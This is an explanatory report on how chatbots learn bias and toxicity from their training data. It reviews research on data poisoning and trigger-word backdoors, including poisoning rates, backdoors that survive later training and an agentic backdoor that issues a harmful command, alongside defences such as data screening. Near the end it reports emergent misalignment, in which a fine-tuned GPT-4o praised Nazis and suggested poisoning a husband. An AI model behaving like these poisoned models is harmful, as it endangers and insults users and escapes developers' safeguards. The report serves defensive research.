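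The relationship was consistent from about the 2,000th training step. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the rise in stereotyping happened in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also learning basic language skills. These results are correlations, but they support the idea that models learn stereotypes the same way they learn the rest of the language.

In *REDDITBIAS*, Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) tested whether DialoGPT had learned stereotypes despite the filter on its training data. They collected Reddit comments that linked a group to a stereotype, such as Jews to greed. They replaced the group's name, for example "Jews" with "Christians", and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two versions. DialoGPT assigned significantly higher probabilities to negative stereotypes about Jews and Muslims than to the same statements about Christians. It showed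 no significant bias on gender, race or sexual orientation.

Barikeri and colleagues think the filter removed much of the openly racist and homophobic language but could not remove subtler associations, such as Jews with violins or Islam with radicalism. This is plausible, but they would have needed an unfiltered DialoGPT to confirm it. Their test also doesn't correct for how common each group's name is on Reddit, which can make one version of a sentence more probable regardless of the stereotype.

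Film scripts contain the same kind of subtle prejudice. For *Hollywood Identity Bias Dataset* (Singh, Roy and colleagues, 2022), two specialists annotated 35 scripts and marked 1,181 of 49,117 sentences (2.4%) as biased. This is close to the 2.28% of film dialogue that Henderson and colleagues' detector marked as offensive, but the two figures measure different things. In one script, a character refuses to trust a doctor who can't speak English, in a line that contains no offensive word. Other lines were biased only because of who was speaking, so the annotators needed information about the characters. A film may make clear that a prejudiced character is a villain, but a context-response pair made from the subtitles keeps only the line and the few before it.

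Developers can't easily remove these associations from one part of a model while the training text still contains them. Henderson and colleagues trained two language models on the same large text collection. One started from ordinary word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), and the other from embeddings that earlier researchers had adjusted to reduce gender bias. Henderson's team then had both models continue text that mentioned stereotypically male or female occupations.

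When adjusted embeddings replaced ordinary ones, the male share of gendered words after male-stereotyped occupations fell from 75.5% to 74.4%. Most of the gendered words were male even after female-stereotyped occupations, where the share fell only from 71.5% to 69.6%. The models had presumably learned most of the imbalance from the training text itself.

### Who posts, who replies and what gets upvoted

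Models can learn very different prejudices from two datasets of the same size. In *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, Wald and Pfahler (2023) fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-Neo, an open model, on posts and comments from each of six online communities, using between 1.5 and 2.8 million examples per community. They then asked the fine-tuned models and the original GPT-Neo neutral questions about 15 groups and scored the answers for sentiment, from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The table shows average scores for two of the groups.

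| Fine-tuning data | Christians | Muslims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-Neo) | 0.300 | 0.170 | 0.130 |
| ChristianChat, a Christian forum | 0.316 | 0.080 | 0.236 |
| Ummah, a Muslim forum | 0.174 | 0.143 | 0.031 |
| NoNewNormal, a Reddit forum opposed to COVID-19 measures | 0.119 | −0.018 | 0.137 |
| WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum about share trading | −0.059 | −0.066 | 0.007 |

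Training on the Christian forum nearly doubled the difference, and training on the Muslim forum almost eliminated it. The ChristianChat model's answers were also among the least toxic. The WallStreetBets model was by far the most toxic, producing 18 of the 20 most toxic answers, yet it was almost equally negative about Christians and Muslims and noticeably more positive about Jews, at 0.078. A developer who chose between these datasets by toxicity score alone would have picked the one that produced the largest gap between Christians and Muslims.

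Wald and Pfahler trained only one model per community, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Their scoring tools were also biased, rating the word "poor" as negative and "gay" as severely toxic. All seven models' replies seemed more positive about rich people than poor people, but the tools may have created much of that difference. Comparisons between models are more reliable, since the questions and tools stayed the same.

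Votes can select for prejudice too. Developers often want the best replies on a forum, and upvotes are a convenient way to find them. This probably favours useful answers on a forum for computer problems, but it may favour insults on a forum whose members share a prejudice. Suppose 1% of replies are hostile and those replies are twice as likely as the rest to reach the developer's minimum number of upvotes. Almost 2% of the replies the developer keeps will then be hostile.

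### What later training does to social bias

Instruction tuning and preference training appear to suppress social bias more than they remove it. Yahia and colleagues examined three small models, from the OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, before and after this training. They disturbed each model's internal representation of the word that named a group, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original values one location at a time to see where the preference returned.

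The important places in the models were nearly the same before and after later training. Values copied from a model's earlier version also worked in its finished version, and vice versa. The strength of the stereotypes changed modestly and inconsistently. Preferences for stereotypes about professions rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2, while racial stereotyping fell slightly in all three models.

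In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. They asked it directly whether it agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative traits. Later training reduced agreement from 49.6% to 8.13%. They also asked the model to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". After the same training, the share of answers that linked "black" to the negative word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

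The researchers think the trained model gave biased answers because it represented "black" as a colour in the matching task, so the safeguards it had learned for questions about race had no effect. When they made a smaller Llama 3 model represent the words as races, the share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

The 91.4% figure probably overstates the model's racial prejudice. When Sun and colleagues replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the share fell to 38.5%, below the 50% that would show no preference. A model that treats "black" as a colour may associate it with guilt because of phrases such as "black mark". The study gives stronger evidence that later training reduces bias mainly where the model detects that a question is about race.

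Some newer models also refuse to apply negative stereotypes more often than positive ones. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1. In one task, the models had to say which group a description fitted. In questions about race, they refused 13.6% of negative descriptions and 3.4% of positive ones. For caste, the rates were 8.7% and 1.0%. When they answered, they nearly always chose the group that matched the stereotype.

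Some of these answers may show knowledge of a prejudice rather than agreement with it. A model that says which caste people "considered pure" could be describing the caste system correctly. The figures from Kumar and colleagues do not consistently support their conclusion that models resist stereotypes when asked directly and reproduce them when asked indirectly. When the models chose which group should get authority or resources, 98% of their answers were stereotyped, compared with 81.5% when they completed sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the stereotype in only 15.6% of its answers about which of two scenarios was more plausible. The study gives firmer evidence that a bias score depends heavily on the task and on how often the model refuses.

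Suppressing a stereotype is still valuable, because a stereotype that never appears in a reply doesn't insult anyone. But the developer must then rely on the model to detect every situation in which the stereotype matters.

### How unintended toxicity is distributed

Toxicity learned from ordinary conversation usually appears in many contexts and needs no particular trigger word. It is more common on some topics than others because people are more abusive about some subjects and groups. Models trained on the same data tend to share it.

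Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of a Pythia model that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. The ten versions had similar overall stereotype scores on two benchmarks, with standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.84 percentage points. Scores for individual biases varied more. Those for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by as much as 19.44 points between versions, although part of this difference may be due to a small number of test sentences.

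The researchers tested 25 models trained on different mixtures of text, and most had broadly similar biases. Removing Reddit from one mixture brought gender bias closer to neutral on both benchmarks, but it moved racial bias in opposite directions on the two. Reddit is evidently not the only source of these stereotypes, so removing one notorious source may change little.

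## How deliberately planted content makes a chatbot toxic

Ordinary abuse is scattered over whatever people happened to argue about, but an attacker can put a few hundred insults behind a single word.

### Routes and motives

Supplying a dataset gives an attacker more control than any other route that Cheruvu and colleagues list. An attacker who publishes a collection of conversations, or sells one to a developer, writes both sides and chooses which message each toxic reply follows. An attacker who poses as a user of a chatbot that learns from its conversations writes only one side and has to work with whatever the chatbot answers.

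Anyone can post on the open web, but most posts never reach a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for comments under web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. They then put planted comments into saved copies of such pages and ran the copies through the software that prepares an open pretraining dataset. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is the product of the three figures:

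0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

If someone tried to plant text on every page, the affected documents would still make up about twice Wikipedia's share of that dataset. Pages with ordinary comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, so the filters were mostly rejecting comment pages and hardly detected planted text. The estimate is probably too high for abuse, because Graf and colleagues planted short questions and answers, and moderators are more likely to delete insults. The researchers also posted nothing on live sites, some of which block automated comments.

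People plant content for various reasons, few of which involve abuse. One recent campaign is a protest against AI companies. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a Reddit group that started in January had 46,000 followers by August. Its members post invented stories for AI systems to pick up, and for a time DuckDuckGo's AI search summary showed users the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The claim was not toxic, and it may not have come from training, because search summaries usually draw on pages found when the user asks the question. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its content was clearly satire.

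Companies have a commercial motive for planting content. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the group's work resembles what brands do to influence AI answers. Waight and colleagues pointed out that governments have a political motive. Both would mostly want a chatbot to stay polite while misleading people.

Someone who wants a chatbot to insult people is probably acting out of malice or for fun, like the users who taught Microsoft's Tay to post offensive messages. Weeks and colleagues warn of attackers who want a chatbot to bully people with certain political beliefs, or to use violent language when a conversation touches on a minority.

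### Competing with ordinary replies

Ordinary replies in the training data dilute the effect of indiscriminate poisoning. Suppose 10,000 training pairs start with a greeting, and 100 of the replies are planted insults. A model that matched its data perfectly would answer one greeting in 100 with an insult. If the developer adds 90,000 greetings with friendly replies, the rate falls to one in 1,000.

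A backdoor keeps planted insults from competing with friendly replies elsewhere in the training data. Suppose an attacker plants 100 insults, all in reply to messages with a rare word that occurs nowhere else in the data. Every example with that word then ends in an insult, however many friendly greetings the developer adds. The attacker only needs enough examples for the model to learn to associate the word with insults.

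### An experiment on two chatbots that learn from users

In 2023 Weeks and colleagues tried both kinds of poisoning on two chatbots that learn from users after release, both tiny by current standards. They built one, DD-BART, by fine-tuning a language model with 140 million parameters on 13,118 everyday conversations from websites for English learners. The other was a version of BlenderBot with 400 million parameters, which Facebook had already tuned on curated conversations that showed empathy, knowledge and personality.

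Testing on people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so other chatbots acted as the users. The researchers generated 24,000 conversations for each chatbot. Each conversation had ten turns, five of them the user's, and the user's turns served as the responses to learn from. This gave 120,000 context-response pairs, and each of five training runs used a random 60,000 of them.

The injection rate is the share of conversations in which a false user wrote at least one toxic message. In indiscriminate poisoning, the false user was abusive at every opportunity, so a rate of 1% means up to about 600 planted toxic replies among the 60,000 pairs. The abuse came from three sources: random toxic tweets, a chatbot trained on toxic Reddit comments, and a general language model prompted to be rude. The table shows the highest response toxicity rate that any of the three produced.

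| Injection rate (share of conversations) | DD-BART, clean inputs | DD-BART, toxic inputs | BlenderBot, clean inputs | BlenderBot, toxic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00% | 0.64% | 0.04% | 0.58% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 13.78% | 0.20% | 4.74% |
| 5% | 0.98% | 24.26% | 1.14% | 22.74% |
| 10% | 3.42% | 37.80% | 2.66% | 31.78% |
| 20% | 12.22% | 52.90% | 5.60% | 39.22% |
| 30% | 21.98% | 60.52% | 7.60% | 43.22% |

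At a rate of 1%, DD-BART already replied toxically to about one in seven toxic inputs, but to only six of 5,000 clean ones. The difference is probably due to how many non-toxic replies the chatbot could learn from in each case. After a false user's first insult, the later planted replies had abuse in their contexts, and the simulated honest users provided few calm replies to abuse. When planted insults followed harmless messages, the training data also contained tens of thousands of ordinary replies to such messages.

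A developer who tested this chatbot only on small talk would therefore have found almost nothing wrong at 1%. The high figures in the table are probably underestimates because the classifier has limited recall.

The source of the abuse mattered most for clean inputs. At a rate of 30%, DD-BART replied toxically to 21.98% of clean inputs when the abuse came from the Reddit-trained chatbot, but to only 1.52% when it came from random tweets. Weeks and colleagues think insults that fit the conversation are easier to learn. But the general language model's insults were also replies to the conversation, and they led to toxic replies to only 1.96% of clean inputs, so fit can't be the whole explanation.

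In the backdoor attack, the planted abuse always followed a harmless message containing the trigger word. About two of the user's five turns in a poisoned conversation were abusive, so an injection rate of 10% means roughly 2,400 toxic replies among 60,000 pairs. The table gives response toxicity rates for harmless inputs with and without the trigger.

| Injection rate | DD-BART, varied abuse: with trigger | without | BlenderBot, varied abuse: with trigger | without | BlenderBot, repetitive abuse: with trigger | without |
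|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.00% | 7.44% | 0.08% |
| 5% | 48.80% | 0.52% | 8.06% | 0.18% | 28.40% | 0.38% |
| 10% | 74.82% | 1.30% | 6.48% | 0.34% | 70.58% | 0.56% |
| 30% | 89.62% | 3.28% | 2.18% | 0.36% | 99.50% | 0.58% |

With a backdoor at a 10% poisoning rate, DD-BART replied toxically to 74.82% of harmless inputs with the trigger and 1.30% of those without it. Indiscriminate poisoning at the same rate produced toxic replies to only 3.42% of clean inputs, although it could draw on more than twice as many insults. The backdoor hardly changed automatic measures of conversation quality.

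These results come from simulated users and from chatbots that lacked the preference training most current ones receive. No defenses were in place, either. When toxicity filters were used, they removed most of the effect until the attacker disguised the abuse.

### Why BlenderBot resisted, and when it didn't

At an injection rate of 30%, BlenderBot replied toxically to clean inputs about a third as often as DD-BART. Planting varied abuse in its training data barely gave it a backdoor. Weeks and colleagues suspect that training on empathetic conversations protected it. This is plausible because a chatbot that has firmly learned to answer kindly needs more contrary examples to change.

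However, the two chatbots differed in other ways that could have had the same effect. BlenderBot was nearly three times as large as DD-BART and trained for a sixteenth as many steps, though with a higher learning rate (the setting that controls how much each step changes the model). A second copy of BlenderBot played its honest users, so most of the replies it learned from were ones it might have given anyway, whereas a different, larger chatbot played DD-BART's honest users. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence that a developer can protect a chatbot by training it on kind conversations.

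BlenderBot's resistance also had limits. At a rate of 30%, it replied toxically to as many as 43.22% of toxic inputs. When the planted insults shared more of their wording, the trigger drew toxic replies 70.58% of the time at a rate of 10% and 99.50% at 30%. A phrase that recurs in many insults gains much more probability than any one of a hundred different insults, which each gain only a little.

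Repetition makes the attack easier to detect, because a developer can search the data for phrases that recur too often. With varied abuse, BlenderBot's backdoor became weaker as the injection rate rose from 5% to 30%, and Weeks and colleagues don't explain why.

### Does the share or the number of planted examples matter?

Weeks and colleagues always trained on the same number of pairs, so the share and the number of planted examples rose together. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more clean text. Each dataset also included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

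A hundred planted documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, these made up 0.00016% of the training text. At Graf and colleagues' success rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 web pages to get 250 documents into a dataset.

The number of planted examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Some of the examples taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. According to the formula they fitted to the results, an attacker would need only three or four more planted examples if the dataset were a hundred times larger. They warn that other formulas could fit too, but in all of their data the number needed depends only weakly on the size of the dataset.

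The competition argument predicts this result for a backdoor. It also predicts that the share of poisoned documents in the training data matters for indiscriminate poisoning, which Souly and colleagues didn't test. Their result is therefore no evidence that 250 abusive documents would make a large model insult everyone.

The figure of 250 is not a general threshold for backdoors either. Weeks and colleagues planted about 240 varied insults behind a trigger, an injection rate of 1%, and DD-BART learned almost nothing from them. At 5%, or about 1,200 insults, the trigger worked nearly half the time. Gibberish may be easier to learn than a range of insults that suit the conversation. Training settings also matter. When Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, raising the learning rate cut the number of examples needed from 90 to 20.

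Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests that included a particular user name. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists, which contained no German, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German 72.0% of the time when a question contained the name and never otherwise.

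The proposed explanation is that every planted example contains both the task and the trigger, so a model can't learn from these examples which of the two goes with the hidden trait. Examples of the same task without the trigger show that the trait goes with the trigger.

The effect also occurred with other kinds of planted content. In one test, a model trained on 600 old-fashioned bird names adopted a 19th-century persona in at most 10% of its answers to the trigger name. After the researchers added 20,000 modern bird names, this rose to 71.9%. A minimum number of old names was still necessary. When the researchers used only 100 with another model and kept the dataset the same size, that model adopted the persona in 7.7% of its answers.

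Clarke and colleagues didn't plant insults, but their finding matters when investigating a suspicious batch of conversations. Fine-tuning a model on the batch alone may produce no toxic replies, even if the batch creates a backdoor when mixed with the rest of the data.

Larger models seem to learn planted behaviour faster. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful. Larger models picked up the harmful behaviour more quickly in most model families, though probably not in Gemma 2.

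One of Bowen and colleagues' datasets contained hostile answers about Joe Biden, written in the style of a Fox News presenter. With at most 100 of these answers in the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the maximum score for bias against him. The researchers meant this dataset to represent a developer's careless selection of news, not an attack, but an attacker could have planted the same answers with the same result.

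### When planted abuse meets existing prejudice

Prejudice that a model learned from ordinary text may make planted abuse worse. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) added questions in African American English to the fine-tuning data, each with a toxic answer that expressed one of ten stereotypes about Black people. The rest of the data was ordinary instructions and answers. After fine-tuning, they gave each model the same inputs in African American English and in standard English and scored the replies for toxicity with Detoxify.

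The table gives toxicity scores, apparently on a scale of 0 to 100. Each cell lists the score for African American English first, then the score for standard English.

| Model | No planted examples | 200 planted, about 4,000 clean | 200 planted, 15,000 clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 5.30 / 0.80 | 35.07 / 4.47 | 2.43 / 1.82 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.60 / 0.30 | 23.84 / 11.50 | 66.10 / 7.40 |
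| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.99 / 0.37 | 14.53 / 4.85 | 19.95 / 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.95 / 0.74 | 2.46 / 2.10 | 24.10 / 1.90 |

In the larger Llama model, 200 planted examples among about 4,000 clean ones raised the score for African American English from 5.30 to 35.07, but the score for standard English only from 0.80 to 4.47. Much of this gap came from the experiment's design, because all the planted questions were in African American English and the dialect therefore worked as a trigger. To test whether models are especially prone to learning abuse towards speakers of this dialect, the researchers would also have had to plant the same answers after questions in standard English.

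Other findings more strongly suggest that the two sources compounded each other. The larger Llama model's replies to African American English already scored higher before any poisoning. The unpoisoned models refused hostile test prompts, but the poisoned models answered them with racial slurs that weren't in the planted examples. The models must have learned those words earlier, presumably in pretraining.

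Abbas and colleagues conclude that the planted examples weakened the safeguards that had kept existing prejudice out of the replies. But they note that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, so the planted examples may have caused only part of the change.

The scores vary too erratically to show how much poisoning is dangerous. The same 200 examples had a stronger effect among 15,000 clean ones in three of the models, as Clarke and colleagues' work might suggest, but almost no effect in the larger Llama model. Yet that model had scored 16.58 for African American English with only 50 planted examples among 15,000. Abbas and colleagues give a single score for each condition, so chance differences between training runs could explain much of this variation. Detoxify may also have missed some of the harm, since GPT-4o detected stereotypes in 72% of the larger Llama model's replies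 at the highest poisoning rate.

A backdoor triggered by a dialect is worse for users than one triggered by a rare word. Few people will type the rare word by accident, but someone who writes in that dialect will get abusive replies to nearly every message.

### Whether later training removes it

Fine-tuning sometimes removes behaviour that an attacker planted in the pretraining text. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on text that favoured one brand over its rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the total, their largest model preferred the favoured brand in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Less than 15% of the original effect remained in their two largest models, compared with about 40% in the smallest.

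Souly and colleagues also weakened their backdoors. With enough clean fine-tuning, Llama almost completely stopped complying with harmful requests after the trigger. A hundred corrective examples, in which German questions had English answers, cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's switching to German to below 30%. But these examples targeted the behaviour the researchers had planted, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't prepare such specific examples. The researchers didn't test a realistic sequence of later training.

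Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor planted in pretraining text survived later training. They put a harmful computer command in 0.1% of the pretraining text of models meant to carry out tasks on a user's machine. The models then went through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Afterwards, when requests contained a trigger that can occur naturally, the model with 4 billion parameters issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests, compared with 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion. With an artificial trigger, the larger model's figure was only 10.5%.

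*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that fine-tuning software agents on clean data substantially weakened planted behaviour, but later reinforcement learning could preserve or strengthen what remained.

Larger models lost more of the planted behaviour in Graf and colleagues' experiment but kept more of it in Hu and colleagues'. The trigger may explain the difference. A preference between brands affects ordinary answers, which later training broadly reshapes. Clean data rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to change how the model responds to the trigger. If that is right, later training should reduce indiscriminate toxicity more reliably than a toxic backdoor. However, Llama lost its backdoor, so a trigger does not guarantee that planted behaviour will survive, and none of these four studies planted abuse.

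If an attacker plants material in the fine-tuning data, there may be no later training stage to weaken its effect. A company that fine-tunes a finished model on a poisoned dataset usually releases the result without further training. A chatbot that learns from its users keeps training, but the same attacker can join the new conversations it learns from.

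## Screening training data before use

Toxic material is easiest to deal with before a model is trained on it. A developer can look up where the conversations came from, search them for repeated text, score each reply with a toxicity classifier, look for words that tend to precede toxic replies, and have people read a sample. The checks that take the least work usually come first, because they leave less text for the others.

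### Records of origin

A good record lists the website or supplier of each context-response pair, the date of collection and, where privacy law allows, a code for the account used to post the reply. These details help most against unintended toxicity, since some sources, such as political forums, are far more abusive than others.

Records of where data came from also help with planted text that arrives in bulk. If a developer finds planted insults in one purchased file, they can remove everything else from the same seller. These records are less useful against someone who posts on a popular forum, because the planted posts come from the same source as thousands of genuine ones.

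### Repeated text

A search for repeated text can find both unintended and planted toxicity, because some ordinary users and some attackers post the same insult hundreds of times.

A program can find near-duplicates by measuring how much wording two replies share. Weeks and colleagues took the longest stretch of text that appears in both replies and divided its length by that of the shorter reply. "You are a hopeless cook" and "You are a hopeless driver" share four words in a row out of five, a score of 0.8. The researchers scored 10,000 random pairs of planted insults. The insults that gave BlenderBot a strong backdoor generally scored higher than the varied ones that barely worked.

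A dataset of 100,000 replies has about 5 billion possible pairs, so practical programs group replies that share a short phrase and compare replies only within each group. Most matches will be harmless, such as "thank you so much". The search also fails when the abuse is varied, and a language model can easily write varied insults.

### Scoring replies in context

A toxicity classifier needs to read each reply together with the preceding turns, or it will miss replies that agree with abuse. Cheruvu and colleagues made such a classifier from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse unsafe requests. They showed it a context-response pair and asked whether it would be safe to write the next turn. They then compared the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", and labelled the pair toxic if "no" got at least half. The method needs no labelled examples because it relies on the model's existing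 safety training.

They tested it on 12,000 pairs with insults, threats or hate speech, and on 2,200 pairs whose harm depends more on context. In the second set, the reply agreed with a toxic remark, expressed a biased opinion or ignored a user's distress. Each test also included an equal number of clean pairs.

They report the results as F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

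F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. On the insults, threats and hate speech, Perspective had a precision of 99.3% and a recall of 52.1%, which gives an F1 of 68.4%. Averaged over the two tests, the best Llama 2 models had an F1 of 90.3%, OpenAI's moderation service 74.5% and Perspective 70%.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of harm. The table shows the share of toxic pairs that the two moderation services caught.

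| Kind of toxic reply | OpenAI's moderation service | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Insult, threat or hate speech | 55.3% | 52.1% |
| Agreement with a toxic remark | 69.5% | 84.0% |
| Biased opinion | 83.7% | 50.5% |
| Ignoring a user's distress | 36.5% | 19.7% |

Perspective's 84.0% for toxic agreement is surprising because the tool does not consider how a reply relates to the conversation before it. The hateful remark in the context probably triggered the flag. If so, Perspective would also flag a pair in which someone calmly objects to that remark, which a developer would want to keep. The test could not reveal this mistake because all the clean pairs came from the friendly conversations in PersonaChat. Llama 2 might make the same mistake, so a developer should test any classifier on calm replies to abuse before relying on it.

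The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 classified insults, threats and hate speech better than the 70-billion-parameter version, with an average F1 of 91.2% compared with 79.6% over ten wordings of the question. The larger model's recall varied between wordings with a standard deviation of almost 19 percentage points. Changing a few words in the question can therefore matter more than changing the model.

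Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models should be better at following a conversation. However, Cheruvu and colleagues found that even a guard model from the newer Llama 3 family, designed to label unsafe text, struggled with the pairs whose harm depends on context.

A classifier also does better if its training examples resemble the text it has to screen. Lin and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service had a recall of 11.7% on the chatbot messages in ToxicChat. A small classifier reached 37.2% when they trained it on a combination of older toxicity datasets, and 68.7% when they trained it on other ToxicChat messages.

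Screening is harder when toxic text is planted, because the attacker chooses the kind of abuse. Weeks and colleagues' filter, trained on many kinds of abuse, caught 96.7% of the toxic text planted in DD-BART's training data, while a filter trained only on insults caught 70.1%. For BlenderBot, the figures were 95.8% and 59.8%. An attacker who knows which filter a developer uses can also reword planted text to escape it.

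### What the errors cost

Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 pairs, of which 1,000 are toxic. A filter with 97% recall leaves about 30 toxic pairs in the data, and one with 60% recall leaves 400. If the first filter also has a 2% false-positive rate, it discards 1,980 of the 99,000 non-toxic pairs, and only about a third of the 2,950 pairs it flags are toxic.

The classifiers Cheruvu and colleagues tested have the same trade-off. The table applies their results for insults, threats and hate speech to this dataset.

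| Classifier | Toxic pairs missed | Good pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion parameters | 142 | 2,030 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 447 | 475 |
| Perspective | 479 | 386 |

Llama 2 is the better choice for developers who can spare 2% of the good pairs, as most can. The developer could also have people check the flagged pairs instead of deleting them all, which would take about 16 hours for 2,950 pairs at 20 seconds each. Real conversations would probably produce more false alarms than the table shows, because they include arguments, dark jokes and swearing among friends that PersonaChat lacks.

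### Whose harmless text gets removed

When screening removes 2% of good conversations, they are often not a random 2%, which makes the loss matter more. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used hate-speech datasets. They also found that classifiers trained on these datasets learned the same bias and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect or came from someone who identified as African American.

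The difference was larger for harmless tweets. One classifier marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users.

Suppose a developer applies a filter with these false-positive rates and 60% recall to 1,000 conversations in each kind of English, with ten toxic conversations in each group. Four toxic conversations remain in each group, along with about 532 harmless ones in African American English and about 901 in the other group. The toxic share falls from 1% to 0.75% in African American English and to 0.44% in the other group. The filter therefore removes more harmless conversations in African American English, yet reduces the toxic share there by less.

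Names of groups can cause a similar problem. Perspective made its early mistake with "I am a gay man" because "gay" appeared unusually often in comments that people had labelled toxic, so the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

These are old results, and newer classifiers may be fairer. We can't judge this well from Llama 2's false-positive rate of about 2%, which was measured only on PersonaChat. Developers can test a classifier on their own data by measuring false positives separately on harmless conversations in each dialect, preferably with labels from people who speak it. Sap and colleagues also proposed prompting annotators to consider a writer's likely dialect or race before they rate a tweet.

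### Words that predict toxic replies

Once a classifier has scored the replies, a program can count how often each word in the contexts precedes a toxic reply. Suppose 1% of all replies are toxic and a word occurs in 50 contexts. Chance would produce an average of 0.5 toxic replies to those contexts. If 40 of the replies are toxic, the word might be a backdoor's trigger or the name of a group that people on the forum despise.

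This search works even with a mediocre classifier. A classifier with 60% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would flag about 24 of the 50 replies, or 48%, compared with 2.6% of the whole dataset. The developer can then read all 50 pairs and find the 16 toxic ones that the classifier missed.

Very rare words produce false alarms. If 50,000 words each occur in two contexts, about five of them will precede two toxic replies by chance. Requiring at least ten occurrences avoids nearly all of these false alarms, but the screen would also miss any trigger with fewer examples.

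A trigger made of several common words is harder to find, because each word alone mostly precedes ordinary replies. The program has to count combinations, and 10,000 words form almost 50 million pairs. If the trigger is a dialect, as in Abbas and colleagues' experiment, the search may return dozens of everyday words, and someone has to recognise that they belong to the same dialect.

### Reading a sample

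People can read only a small part of a large dataset, but they can catch unintended and planted toxicity that a classifier misses. The sample they read should therefore include message-reply pairs that the classifier did not flag.

In the example with 100,000 pairs, the filter with 60% recall leaves 400 toxic pairs among 97,420 unflagged ones. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged pairs would contain about four toxic ones, and the chance of finding none is about 2%. With 97% recall, the chance of finding none is 73%. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the filter is not very weak, but poor evidence against a backdoor. If an attacker planted 100 pairs and the filter missed them all, the sample would contain about one on average, and someone reviewing the sample would have no reason to suspect a pattern.

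A classifier can save reviewers work even if it misses most toxic text. Lin and colleagues had four researchers label 720 messages and noticed that few of the toxic ones had very low scores from the Perspective classifier. They then treated every message scoring below about 0.04 as harmless and had people label the rest. This reduced the labeling by about 60%, and they estimated that it missed one toxic message in 48.

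Two people labelled each remaining message and discussed any disagreement, and GPT-4 helped search the messages marked harmless for mistakes. The researchers had agreed on 96.1% of the first 720 messages. This is less impressive than it sounds because about 7% of the messages were toxic, so two people who each marked a random 7% as toxic would agree about 87% of the time.

### Harmful training data without harmful words

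A dataset can make a chatbot toxic even if none of its examples contains an insult, a threat or a prejudiced remark. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes one such effect, which Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues discovered and named emergent misalignment.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each followed by code with an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. It praised the Nazis, and when the researchers posed as a user who'd had enough of their husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. About 20% of its answers to a selection of questions were clearly misaligned, as were 5.9% of its answers to a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

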